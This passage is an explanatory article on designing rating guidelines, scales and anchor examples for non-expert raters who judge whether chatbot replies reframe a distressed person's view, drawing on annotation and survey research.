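The most common flaws were ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings. Such mistakes are easy to make. In their own instructions to the students, Ruan and colleagues defined the flaws under one set of names and then told the students to choose from a list that used different names.

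The 77% is based on readers' opinions of the guidelines, which nobody used to rate anything. Ruan and colleagues report that studies with more flaws in their guidelines generally had lower agreement. For example, a guideline with no flaws had a kappa of 0.81, while one with three flaws had kappas between 0.50 and 0.64. But the guidelines were for different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

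Three of the flaws matter most when raters don't know the technique.

Guidelines can assume prior knowledge even after they have been revised to remove it. One of the examples that Ruan and colleagues wrote for their students asks raters to judge how a piece of code uses the principles of object-oriented programming. The improved version names four principles and explains each one, but it explains polymorphism in terms of parent types and subtypes, which would mean nothing to someone who doesn't program. Defining reframing as "restructuring an appraisal" would fail in the same way. A simple check is to show the definition to someone outside the field and ask them to write a sentence that fits it.

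Ambiguous definitions are harder to notice, because each rater may find the text clear. Another of the examples defines a summary's factual consistency as its faithfulness to the source. A summary that adds a true fact is inconsistent if "the source" means only the document, but consistent if it also includes common knowledge. Under the improved version, raters should mark any information in the summary that is not in the document as inconsistent, even if it is true. "Helps the person see things differently" has a similar problem, because "things" could be the event, the person's own character or what to do next.

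If guidelines don't define the points on a scale, each rater has to invent a standard. Ruan and colleagues improve the instruction "Rate the quality of the website" by labelling 1 "very poor" and 5 "excellent". They also suggest a 3 or 4 for a good site with one major flaw, and a 2 or 3 for a poor site with one redeeming feature. This helps, but a 3 can still describe either kind of site. Words such as "poor" and "excellent" also encourage raters to judge the text as a whole, so a rater might give an "excellent" to a warm reply that contains no reframing.

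### From an expert's definition to visible signs

Researchers can learn what an expert counts as reframing by giving the expert about 30 replies to sort into those that reframe and those that don't, and asking which words decided each case. This tells them more than asking for a definition, which will probably produce a textbook sentence. They should also ask for replies that a beginner would wrongly accept. It is best to do this with two experts separately. If the experts disagree about what counts, non-experts can't resolve the disagreement.

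Manuals for trained coders are another starting point. The *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code v. 2.1*, from CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, is used to classify what counsellors say in motivational interviewing. This style of counselling helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. "Reframe" is one of the manual's 15 main categories for counsellors' statements. A counsellor reframes by suggesting a new meaning for something the client has described, usually changing a negative meaning to a positive one or the reverse. For example, when a client complains that her husband nags her about her medication, the counsellor answers, "Sounds like he's pretty concerned about you."

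Researchers next need to turn the definition into signs that a rater can point to in the text. CASAA tells coders to avoid relying on inference when counting behaviours. Raters can't avoid it completely with reframing, because they have to work out what the person believes. But researchers can make that a separate step, before raters check the reply for a view that differs from that belief.

Raters also need to know what resembles the technique but doesn't count. The manual is especially useful for this because it contrasts each category with similar ones. In one example, a client doubts they can change because something else always needs dealing with first. The reply "Something always gets in the way" reflects the client's statement. "You're a pretty strong person" is praise, with no obvious link to what the client said. "You have clear priorities" is a reframe, because it presents the same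 events as choices instead of failures. All three could pass for encouragement, and a non-expert might well prefer the praise.

Raters should consider the level only after they have found a different view. If they choose the level first, they may base it on their general impression of the reply.

Raters need a default for borderline cases. When CASAA coders can't tell whether a reflection is simple or complex, they record it as simple, and when they are unsure whether a remark is confrontational, they choose another category. In a reframing study, the lower of the two levels is a sensible default, because the non-experts in Kumar and colleagues' study gave higher scores than the experts on most criteria. The experts who provide the reference ratings must use the same default, or the rule will create a difference between the groups.

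Finally, raters need to know what to ignore. Length, fluency and their own agreement with the content often distract raters in any study, and for reframing the guidelines should list warmth first.

Researchers need to adapt an expert manual before giving it to non-expert raters. CASAA wrote its manual for coders who learn the system in stages, and it uses terms such as "valence" (whether a meaning is positive or negative) that other readers may not know. It also sorts statements into categories, whereas a scale from 0 to 3 needs a description of each level. The boundaries between its categories may not suit the study either. If a counsellor offers a different view in a corrective tone that implies the client is mistaken, coders record a confrontation. A study that defines reframing as offering another way to see the situation could reasonably count "You're wrong, she obviously likes you"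 as reframing. The experts have to decide whether such statements count before the raters start.

### A reframing guideline, before and after

Here is an invented guideline paragraph with several of these flaws:

> Rate the chatbot's use of cognitive reappraisal. A good reply helps the person see things in a more positive light and feel understood. Consider how deep and appropriate it is, and use your own judgement. 0 = poor, 3 = excellent.

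Real guidelines contain similar advice. Ruan and colleagues reproduce a set for comparing captions of an image, which describes the choice of the better caption as "your subjective judgement".

A revised version could read:

> You will read a message from a person in distress and a chatbot's reply. Judge how far the reply offers the person another way to see their situation. First, find what the person believes about the situation, such as why it happened or what it means. Then look in the reply for a different explanation or meaning, which can be a statement, a question or just a hint. Choose 0 if there is none, 1 if the reply only hints at another view, 2 if it states a specific other view but gives no reason for it, and 3 if it states a specific other view and gives a reason for it. Comfort, praise, advice and agreement do not count on their own. Neither does a phrase such as "look at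 it another way" unless a different view follows. If the reply offers several views, rate the one with the highest level. If it offers a view and then takes it back, choose 1. If you cannot decide between two levels, choose the lower one. Ignore how warm, long or well written the reply is, and whether you agree with the view it offers.

The revised guideline omits the technical term because raters only need to know what to look for. It also omits "feel understood", which describes the effect of comfort and would lead raters back to judging warmth. "In a more positive light" was misleading because telling someone "you deserve better" may make them feel more positive about themselves without changing their view of the friend.

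Raters now start with the person's belief because the same sentence can reframe one message and not another. "That was out of your control" offers a new view to someone who blames themselves for what happened, but not to someone who already blames bad luck.

Raters using the old guideline had to consider how "deep" and "appropriate" the reply was without a definition of either word. The new levels describe what the reply contains. A rater can defend a score of 2 by pointing out that the reply includes the other view but gives no reason.

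The list of things that don't count covers the most likely mistakes. The rule about phrases covers replies that are worded as reframes but only repeat what the person already thinks. The guidelines include the words "on their own" because a comforting reply can also reframe, and without them a careful rater might give every comforting reply a 0.

The last instruction stops raters from marking down a view they find unconvincing. A rater who has had an unreliable friend may agree with the person that their friend is unreliable too, but the reply still offers another explanation.

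The new levels measure how specific and well supported a reframe is, but an expert might care more about its timing or tact. A counsellor may prefer one short question to a reasoned explanation, because the question lets the person find the new view themselves. If experts would rank a set of replies differently from the order the levels give, the levels need to change, even if they are easy to apply.

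### Revising the guideline with a pilot

Researchers can't foresee every kind of reply, so they need to test the guideline on a small batch first. Several raters score the same replies independently. The researchers then list the replies that received different ratings and ask each rater which words they based their rating on. They sort the disagreements by cause, because only some require a change to the guideline. The cases below are invented.

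| Disagreement | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One rater gave a clear reframe a 0, then reread the reply and noticed a sentence they had missed | A slip | Leave the guideline alone |
| Raters split between 2 and 3 on the reply about the friend's bad month, because some took "Did she suggest another day?" as a reason | A missing rule | Say whether a question can count as a reason |
| The message was only "My dog died on Sunday", and raters imagined different beliefs behind it | A missing rule | Say what to do when the person states no belief, or leave out such messages |
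| Two experts disagreed about the same reply | An unsettled definition | Go back to the experts |
| Raters understood the rule but differed on whether "she's busy" was really a new view | A difference of judgement | Keep the disagreement and collect more ratings |

After changing the guidelines, the researchers test them on replies that the raters haven't seen, because raters may remember what they agreed about the replies they have already discussed.

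In *Collecting Reliable Human Judgements on Machine-Generated Language*, Godwin and Piwek (2016) used this kind of cycle to fix the evaluation of a 2010 competition in which systems generated questions from sentences. The original judges had received only minimal guidelines and agreed poorly. Godwin and Piwek kept the five criteria and their scales but had judges improve the guidelines.

In each round, the judges independently rated about 40 questions based on nine newspaper sentences. They discussed every pair of ratings more than one point apart, looked for a general rule and added it to the guidelines. Then they started again with new sentences. Large disagreements fell from 48 in the first round to 17 in the second and three in the third.

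The first round mostly exposed basic faults, such as poor wording and confusion over which end of the scale was best. In the second round, the judges began to write down questions a rater should ask. When rating ambiguity, for example, a rater should ask whether more information from the sentence could make the generated question more specific. After the third round, the same judges rated the original competition data. The table compares their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) with that of the original judges.

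| Criterion | Original judges | Judges who revised the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Question type | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Grammar and fluency | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Ambiguity | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Variety | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The written guidelines may account for only part of these large gains. The judges had spent three rounds talking to each other, and they could draw on those conversations as well as on the guidelines. Godwin and Piwek therefore called the result an upper bound and planned to test the guidelines on new judges.

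The result for question type also suggests that something other than the flagged disagreements contributed to the rise in agreement. That criterion has only two points, so two judges could never be more than one point apart and the procedure could never flag their disagreements, yet agreement rose about as much as on the other criteria. The flagging rule would also be a poor choice for reframing, because it would miss disagreements between 0 and 1, which are about whether the reply reframes at all.

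For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pilot on seven sets of texts and images. All ten of their professional annotators labelled about 50 items from each set. The researchers separated disagreements caused by unclear rules from real differences of judgement, collected the annotators' questions and revised the guidelines to give a single answer to each question. Five annotators then labelled each of the 1,500 items in every set.

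Agreement on the final labels, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a coefficient for several raters), still ranged from 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgement about the privacy of medical information to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 classes. A pilot therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement, and a task with fewer options isn't necessarily easier. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks, but it could also come from an unclear rule that nobody asked about.

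### When different groups write different rules

The main objection to this cycle is that it rewards agreement within one group. The raters settle each hard case, turn the decision into a rule and then agree more often, but another group could settle the same cases differently and agree just as often.

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six pairs of researchers, called Groups 1 to 6. The title compares the groups' rules to common law, which builds on earlier decisions and so develops differently in different countries. Every group rated chatbot replies in short conversations from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting with the same deliberately simple one-sentence definitions.

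The groups followed LEAP (the Lee et al. Protocol). The two researchers in each group rated 50 replies independently, then compared their ratings in a recorded discussion of up to 30 minutes and agreed on rules. They aimed for an average weighted kappa of 0.7 across the three criteria. If Group 1 or 2 missed this target, its researchers rated the same replies again in a new order before moving on. Groups 3 to 6 received new replies every time. At the end, each researcher rated 400 more replies and wrote a guideline, and the two researchers in each group merged their versions.

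Only two of the six groups, Groups 1 and 2, reached the target. Their agreement fell when they moved to a new set of replies, and they reached 0.7 on that set only at the second attempt, after discussing it. Some of their success may therefore have come from remembering particular replies.

Partners generally agreed with each other more than with members of other groups. The exception was appropriateness, where agreement between groups was fairly high because every group took it to mean that the reply made sense in context. The groups defined information content differently. Group 1 scored how specific a reply was, while Group 2 considered its length and whether the information was correct. Groups 3 and 6 counted the new information in the reply alone, and Groups 4 and 5 took the conversation into account.

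These choices affected which model looked best. The paper lists average ratings for ten sources of replies, one of them human. GPT-3 came first for information content in Group 4's ratings but second to last in Group 6's. It came first or second for appropriateness in all six groups.

Lee and colleagues then gave each group's guideline to online workers who had not helped write it. To qualify, workers had to score above 0.7 for agreement with the researchers in a trial. The table shows the workers' agreement with one another on the main set of replies.

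| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's guideline | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using Group 2's guideline | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using Group 1's, the other Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guideline, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

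Workers usually agreed more when they shared a guideline, which supports the objection, but their agreement was still mostly low. The researchers in Groups 1 and 2 apparently failed to pass on their own understanding through their written guidelines.

Group 4's workers had the highest agreement on information content (0.54) and humanlikeness (0.56), but this may be because they were making much the same judgement three times. Their guideline based all three criteria largely on whether the reply made sense and fitted the conversation, and their average ratings for GPT-3 were almost the same on each criterion (4.54, 4.31 and 4.53).

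The study was small, and the researchers who wrote the guidelines were all co-authors of the paper. It also had no reference ratings, so it can't show which group was closest to the intended meaning. The simple definitions gave the groups more freedom than a detailed expert definition would, so teams studying reframing might diverge less, though they would still have to make their own rules for borderline replies.

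Researchers should test the finished guideline on raters who took no part in writing it. These raters should get only the materials that the real raters will get, and they should rate replies that nobody used in the revision. If they agree with each other much less than the pilot raters did, the pilot raters probably learned something in discussion that the guideline leaves out. The researchers also need to compare the new raters' scores with reference ratings, ideally from an expert who didn't help with the revision either. If they change the text again, they need to repeat the test with new raters and new replies.

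### Complete instructions and readable ones

Guidelines tend to gain rules with each revision, but raters paid by the task have little reason to study a long document. CASAA takes about 20 pages to define its categories for counsellors' statements, which is reasonable for coders who train in stages. The guidelines that Ruan and colleagues collected averaged about 250 words, and the revised reframing guideline above has about 200.

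Ruan and colleagues advise researchers to cover a broad range of cases and to keep the instructions simple, but these aims can conflict. In one of their examples, raters judge a website's design on nine points, including fonts, menus and loading speed. The improved version has three: aesthetics, navigation and functionality. The shorter list is easier to read, but "aesthetics" leaves more to the rater's interpretation than "font choices" does. Shortening a guideline can therefore bring back ambiguity that an earlier revision removed.

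The study also used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones, to write 239 guidelines. More than half had flaws. This was a smaller share than among the published guidelines, but the generated ones were more likely to contain overly rigid and complicated instructions. The most successful prompt produced worse results when a list of flaws to avoid was added.

No study described here shows how long a guideline can be before raters stop reading it. It is sensible for the rating page to include the instructions that raters need for every reply. For reframing, these are the three steps, the levels and the list of things that don't count. Rules for less common cases can go on a linked page. An example text for each level can sometimes replace a paragraph of explanation.

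Researchers can also use the pilot to decide what to cut from the guidelines. If no rater needed a rule, they can probably remove it. If a difficult case appears only once in 200 replies, a button that sends it to an expert may work better than a paragraph that every rater has to read.

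## Choosing the rating scale

The revised guideline asks raters to score each reply from 0 to 3. Several design decisions affect these scores, and researchers have studied most of them in surveys, where people usually report their own opinions or experiences. Raters of a text instead apply a definition someone else wrote, so the survey findings only partly carry over.

### One criterion per scale

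Each criterion needs its own scale. If one scale covers "comfort and insight", a 2 could mean a warm reply with no reframing or a cold reply with a lot of reframing, and researchers can't tell which afterwards.

The definition of a level can also unintentionally include a second criterion. In the rubric that Chi and colleagues used, the highest level for reappraisal describes a reinterpretation that is several sentences long and "preserves emotional validation". A brief, flat reply with an excellent alternative explanation does not fully match this description, so the score depends partly on warmth and length.

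However, splitting a scale can also make ratings less reliable. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked online workers how positive or negative 100 product reviews were. Some versions of the task had one scale from negative to positive, and others had a separate scale for each. Splitting the scale lowered the ICC for single ratings from 0.74 to 0.60 with labelled points and from 0.74 to 0.65 with sliders, but hardly changed it with a blank line that workers clicked on. Workers also took longer with two scales. Positive and negative feelings about a product are largely two ends of one quality, so separating them gained little. Warmth and reframing still need separate scales because they are different qualities.

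The scale should also measure the criterion directly. Some researchers instead ask how strongly raters agree with a statement, such as "The reply offers another view". DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a review of survey research, concluded that direct scales give better measurements, partly because people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. In a rating study, asking about agreement also mixes up how certain the rater is with how far the text meets the criterion, since a rater could strongly agree that a reply offers another view when it only hints at one.

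### The number of levels

Survey researchers disagree about the best number of levels. DeCastellarnau lists studies in favour of five to seven, seven to ten, and eleven, and others that found no difference. *Design of Rating Scales in Questionnaires* (Menold and Bogner, 2016), a guide from the German social science institute GESIS, recommends five to seven. With fewer levels, people can't express the differences they perceive, and with more, the meaning of each level becomes less clear.

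Very short scales usually do worst. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes a study of 1,996 patients discharged from hospital in Switzerland, in which a health questionnaire was more reliable and valid with five answer options than with two or three.

By these standards, a scale from 0 to 3 is short. But a non-expert rating a technique depends on written definitions, whereas a hotel guest can probably tell a 5 from a 6 for satisfaction without them. Another level helps only if experts can say what a reply must contain to reach it. Some survey evidence also supports four levels. DeCastellarnau cites a study in which four-point scales improved reliability when the scale ran from none of a quality to a lot of it. Averaging over several raters also recovers some of the missing detail, because the average can fall between two levels.

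The position of the boundaries between levels can matter as much as their number. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) collected ratings of search results on a six-point scale, then merged the points into shorter scales. A two-level scale divided in the middle performed only slightly worse than the full six points, but a very strict or very lax division did far worse. The raters never used the shorter scales, so this shows only how much information merging loses. It is still a reason to keep a clearly defined level when in doubt, because researchers can merge levels after a study but can't split them.

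### A definition for every level

Many researchers label only the ends of a scale. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) examined 45 papers that used online workers to judge stories, puns and similar texts. Of the 24 papers with a five-point scale, 19 labelled only the end points and five labelled every point.

Most of the evidence favours labelling every point. In DeCastellarnau's review, most studies found that full labelling improved reliability, although two found the opposite. Menold and Bogner explain that labels make the levels clearer, and that people with less formal education benefit most. Labels also make raters less sensitive to irrelevant features of the page. In the web experiments in *Should I label all scale points or just the end points*, the colour of the scale affected people's answers only when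 some points had no label.

A label can still leave the boundary between two levels unclear. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), online workers judged answers that language models wrote to questions about an article. The workers rated each answer "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and explained their choice. Five workers rated each answer, and their agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.33) even after the researchers merged the last three levels. In one example, workers mentioned the same missing information but disagreed about whether the gap was minor or major. A definition such as "gives a reason for the other view" leaves less room for such disagreement.

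Numbered levels also look evenly spaced when they may not be. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the workers' labels and explanations into scores out of 100. The averages for the four levels, from "complete" to "missing all", were 100, 79, 51 and 0. The researchers partly determined these gaps, because they fixed the two end scores and told the model how many points to deduct for each kind of omission. But a reframing scale could easily be just as uneven, and the step from no reframing to a hint of it may matter more to an expert than the step from 2 to 3.

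Full definitions take longer to read, and one study in DeCastellarnau's review found short labels more reliable than complete sentences. A rating page can have both, with a short label on each button and a one-sentence definition beside it.

### Midpoints and "cannot judge"

A neutral midpoint makes sense on a scale with two opposite ends, such as dissatisfied and satisfied. Menold and Bogner report that some people choose it to save effort or to hide that they have no opinion. Most researchers still recommend including it, because people who really are neutral would otherwise have to give a false answer.

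The reframing scale runs from none to a high level, so it has no neutral point. Researchers could create one by running the scale from "confirms the person's view" to "offers another view", but this would combine two criteria. Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.10) between their Endorse and Reframe scores. On a combined scale, a reply that did neither and a reply that did both might get the same middle score.

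A scale from 0 to 4 would have a middle level, meaning a moderate amount of reframing, which raters might choose whenever they were unsure. A scale with four levels has no middle, so unsure raters have to decide between the lower and upper halves.

Menold and Bogner cite one study in which a "don't know" option improved validity and several in which it made no difference. The option lets people with no opinion answer honestly, but tired people can also choose it to avoid effort. Menold and Bogner say researchers can omit it if they are certain that people know the answer.

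Sometimes a text gives raters nothing to judge. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 pieces of writing on five qualities and could answer "N/A" only for characterisation, which a text without characters doesn't have. Raters in the reframing study need a "cannot judge" button because the chatbot's reply may break off after two words, or the person may state no belief that a reply could reframe. If the text can be judged and raters are only hesitating between two levels, they should follow the guideline and choose the lower one.

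Asking for a reason makes raters less likely to use the "cannot judge" button as a shortcut. The button should also be separate from the rating levels, so that raters don't mistake it for the top or bottom of the scale. Recording "cannot judge" as 0 would be an error, because a 0 means the rater looked for reframing and found none.

### Presence first, then degree

Chi and colleagues first asked whether a behaviour was present, then how strong it was on a scale from 1 to 4. An absent behaviour scored 0. Some survey researchers use a similar format for opinions, asking which side a person is on and then how strongly they feel. DeCastellarnau cites two studies in which this format gave better measurements than an ordinary rating scale.

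The presence question is especially useful when a technique is rare, because an average score is then hard to interpret. If 100 replies average 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 3, ten of them may contain a hint of reframing, or three may contain a full reframe and one a hint. The share of replies with any reframing is 10% in the first case and 4% in the second.

Another reason, given by Chi and colleagues, is that weighted kappa is unstable when a behaviour is rare. A presence question doesn't entirely solve this, because kappa for yes-or-no answers can be unstable too. Suppose two raters each find reframing in five of 100 replies. If they have three of those replies in common, kappa is 0.58. If they have only two in common, it falls to 0.37, although they still agree on 94 of the 100 replies. The counts are therefore worth reporting too, including how many of the reframes identified by experts were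 also found by the raters.

Reframing may be common. In the GPT-5.6 replies that Chi and colleagues studied, each of the three Reframe behaviours was present in 68% to 85% of replies, compared with 19% to 40% for the Endorse behaviours. Chi and colleagues therefore compared replies mainly by the strength of Reframe behaviours and the presence of Endorse behaviours. A pilot can show whether presence or strength varies more in a new set of replies.

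The two questions also distinguish raters who miss reframing from those who misjudge its strength. If the reference rating for a reply is 1, a rater who gives it a 0 and a rater who gives it a 2 are both one point away, but only the first has missed the reframing. That rater may need a better description of what to look for, while the second may need a clearer boundary between levels. Chi and colleagues used this distinction to report how often non-experts missed a behaviour altogether.

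Researchers could calculate the same figures from a single scale by counting every score above 0 as a yes. But a rater who likes a reply may find it easy to click 1 on a row of buttons, while asking directly whether the reply contains another view makes them commit to having found one. This advantage is plausible, but Chi and colleagues didn't compare the two formats.

The lowest strength level must describe a technique that is present but weak. In the rubric by Chi and colleagues, level 1 for reappraisal is "No Effort (No Reappraisal)", although raters should rate strength only after saying that reappraisal is present. Two raters who both see no reappraisal could therefore give different scores, one recording 0 for absent and the other recording 1.

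The reframing scale avoids this overlap. Raters first answer the question "Does the reply offer, or invite the person to consider, a different explanation or meaning from the one they believe?" The answer determines which levels they can choose.

| Presence | Level | Short label | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | None | The reply offers no view that differs from the person's own. |
| Yes | 1 | Hint | The reply suggests that there may be another view but does not say what it is. |
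| Yes | 2 | Specific view | The reply states a specific other view but gives no reason for it. |
| Yes | 3 | Specific view with a reason | The reply states a specific other view and gives a reason for it. |

Levels 1 and 2 resemble levels 2 and 3 in the rubric by Chi and colleagues. Level 3 replaces their highest level, so that raters look for a reason and don't have to assess skill, length or warmth.

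Hurried raters may learn to answer "no" because it lets them skip the second question. To make the effort more equal, the page could ask raters who answer "yes" to highlight the other view in the reply, and raters who answer "no" to highlight the person's belief in the message.

### Sliders and best-worst choices

A slider lets raters choose any point between two ends, usually 0 and 100. Han and colleagues compared sliders with a seven-point scale and the blank line, collecting ten ratings of each review in each format. On a single scale, the slider and the seven-point scale were equally consistent, with an ICC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the line. They were also equally accurate, with average ratings that had a correlation of 0.881 with the reviewers' own star ratings, compared with 0.877 for the line. The slider was the fastest format.

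Sliders are fast for judging whether a product review is positive, but most people can already make that judgment. When Han and colleagues had workers rate chatbot replies with sliders, the correlation between different workers' ratings was only about 0.3. A slider for reframing would also have about a hundred positions, and the guideline defines only four of them. Raters would have to decide for themselves what the others mean, and DeCastellarnau notes that people often round to multiples of five on such scales.

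In a best-worst task, raters usually see four texts and choose the ones with the most and the least of a quality. This removes the problem of one rater's 2 being another's 3. Han and colleagues considered the method robust enough to use as the standard against which they compared the other formats. They repeated the choices in three rounds to sort the reviews into 27 ordered groups, but every round requires going through all the texts again. They cite an estimate that best-worst choices take about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories, and recommend the slider as a faster method with similar results.

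### Rating texts one at a time or together

Karpinska and colleagues showed in 2021 how much ratings can depend on what else is on the page. Online workers and three English teachers rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often drifted away from their prompts. The scale ran from 1 to 5, with labels only at the ends. The workers rated the human stories on three different days, so the first row has ranges.

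| Raters and display | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind of story | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

When workers saw only one kind of story, they barely distinguished GPT-2 from the human writers. When they saw both kinds side by side, their average ratings differed in the same direction as the teachers' averages. But individual workers still agreed poorly, with alphas of 0.20 or less, so showing the stories together improved the comparison between the two sources more than the rating of any one story. Many workers were also careless. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story.

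The teachers could tell the two kinds of story apart without seeing them together, but they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, and they asked for a standard rubric. Defining each level of the scale might therefore have given the workers some of the benefit they got from seeing a second story.

Later work tested more careful raters and better texts. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The table shows the translators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on which translation was better.

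| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

For English to German, agreement was 0.23 when the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.36 when they marked errors in two side by side, and 0.24 when they just chose the better of two. Choosing cost about a third less but was worse at capturing subtle differences. Seeing two translations therefore helped most when the translators still judged each one in detail. It also made their error marking more consistent. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, the translators marked it in both 68% of the time side by side, compared with 27% when they saw one translation at a time.

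Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a clearer advantage for comparing items in pairs. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Their agreement on the order of the paintings, measured with Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

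The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalised the number of judgements, but comparing every pair is still a lot of work, since 90 chatbot replies form 4,005 pairs. The experts also already knew what to look for in a painting. Non-experts who mistake warmth for reframing could make very consistent comparisons by choosing the warmer reply each time.

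Even perfect comparisons produce only a ranking and don't show whether the technique is present. If neither of two chatbots ever reframes, one of them can still win most of the comparisons, and a reader might conclude that it reframes well. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem because their comparisons produced scores in arbitrary units. To link those scores to the scale from 1 to 5, they used paintings whose ratings the experts had agreed on.

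Some researchers use both methods for different questions. In *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories that language models assemble from fragments of existing text, three raters answered yes-or-no questions about 30 single stories, and three raters compared 20 pairs. In the reframing study, the researchers could show raters both chatbots' replies to the same message, in random order and without the chatbots' names, and have them answer the presence and degree questions for each reply. If both replies receive the same level above 0 in many pairs, the researchers can then ask raters which reply in each pair reframes more.

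## Writing, choosing and testing anchor examples

Each level of the reframing scale has a one-sentence definition, but two raters can interpret the same definition differently. For example, Level 2 requires a specific other view. One rater may accept "She might have a lot going on" as specific, while another may require more detail about what is going on. Researchers can often settle such questions with an anchor example, a short text that they show to raters as an instance of one level.

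*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) develops a scale for rating what surgeons say to trainees during operations. One criterion, scored from 1 to 5, is actionability, or how easily the trainee could act on a remark. The definition of a 3 is "Some guidance, but lacks precision," which could describe almost any short instruction. The examples make the difference between levels clearer, with "Adjust your grip" at 3 and "Move your needle holder 2 cm forward" at 5.

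Every example also contains details unrelated to its level. A rater who saw only the needle holder example might conclude that a 5 needs a measurement, but another example of a 5, "Sweep left and then buzz," has none. (To buzz tissue is to seal it with an electric current.) Raters therefore need the definition too, and they should read it first. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs national school tests in the United States, trains scorers of written answers in this order. According to its *Training Packets*, a trainer reads out the description of each level, goes through the anchor papers with the scorers, and then moves on to practice answers.

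### Sorting examples back to their criteria

Researchers who study job performance have used anchor examples since 1963, when Smith and Kendall introduced the behaviourally anchored rating scale. Points on the scale come with descriptions of what an employee might do at that level. To produce these examples, people who know the job first describe incidents they have seen. A second group, who don't know which criterion or level each incident was meant to illustrate, then matches each incident to a criterion and rates it. Researchers call this step retranslation, because translators check their work similarly by having someone else translate it back into the original language.

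Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994), in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*, used this procedure for the US Army and reported their cut-offs:

1. In seven workshops, 93 supervisors learned how to write a usable incident and then spent about two and a half hours writing. They described what a supervisor had done, the background and the consequences. They produced 841 incidents.
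2. Three psychologists grouped the incidents independently, compared their groupings and revised them until they had 12 criteria, such as resolving conflicts between employees.
3. The team cut the incidents to 600, mostly by removing those that were illegible, incomplete, repetitive or about several criteria at once.
4. A different group of 66 supervisors sorted the incidents, with at least 16 people judging each one. They chose the criterion that an incident fitted and rated the behaviour from 1 (extremely ineffective) to 9 (extremely effective).
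5. The team removed two judges whose sorting matched the majority only 53% and 56% of the time. The average was 84%.
6. The team kept an incident if at least half of its judges had chosen the same criterion. This left 421.
7. Of these, the team kept the incidents whose ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are) of 1.333 or less. This left 325.

Just over half of the 600 incidents passed both cut-offs, including 26 of 32 for safety and health but only nine of 28 for resolving conflicts. Researchers therefore need many more candidates than they plan to use, especially for criteria that depend on judgement.

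Fewer than 3% of the surviving incidents were in the middle third of the scale, so Sadacca and colleagues had to write most of the middle descriptions themselves. The workshops had asked for examples of good and poor supervision, which probably explains much of the shortage. The limit on spread may also have removed some middling incidents, because judges can disagree about these in both directions, while judges who think an incident is terrible all rate it near 1. A reframing study would have the same problem if researchers asked counsellors for good and bad replies. They would get few hints (level 1) and few views without a reason (level 2), so they should ask for replies at each level separately.

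Non-experts can write the candidate anchor examples. In *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) asked people online to respond to 12 job interview questions about social skills. The answers from 68 respondents were good enough to build anchored scales. In a reframing study, ordinary writers could be a good source of replies that are kind but don't reframe. Experts would still have to sort the replies, because people who can't yet recognise reframing can't say which level a reply illustrates.

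Anchor examples can also come from real replies. NCES chooses anchor papers and practice answers from 200 sample answers to each question. A committee of educators and subject specialists reviews the selection and uses it to refine the scoring guide. Looking for examples therefore also tests the definitions. If nobody can find or write a convincing level 1 reply, the level may not be worth having.

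### Which snippets to keep

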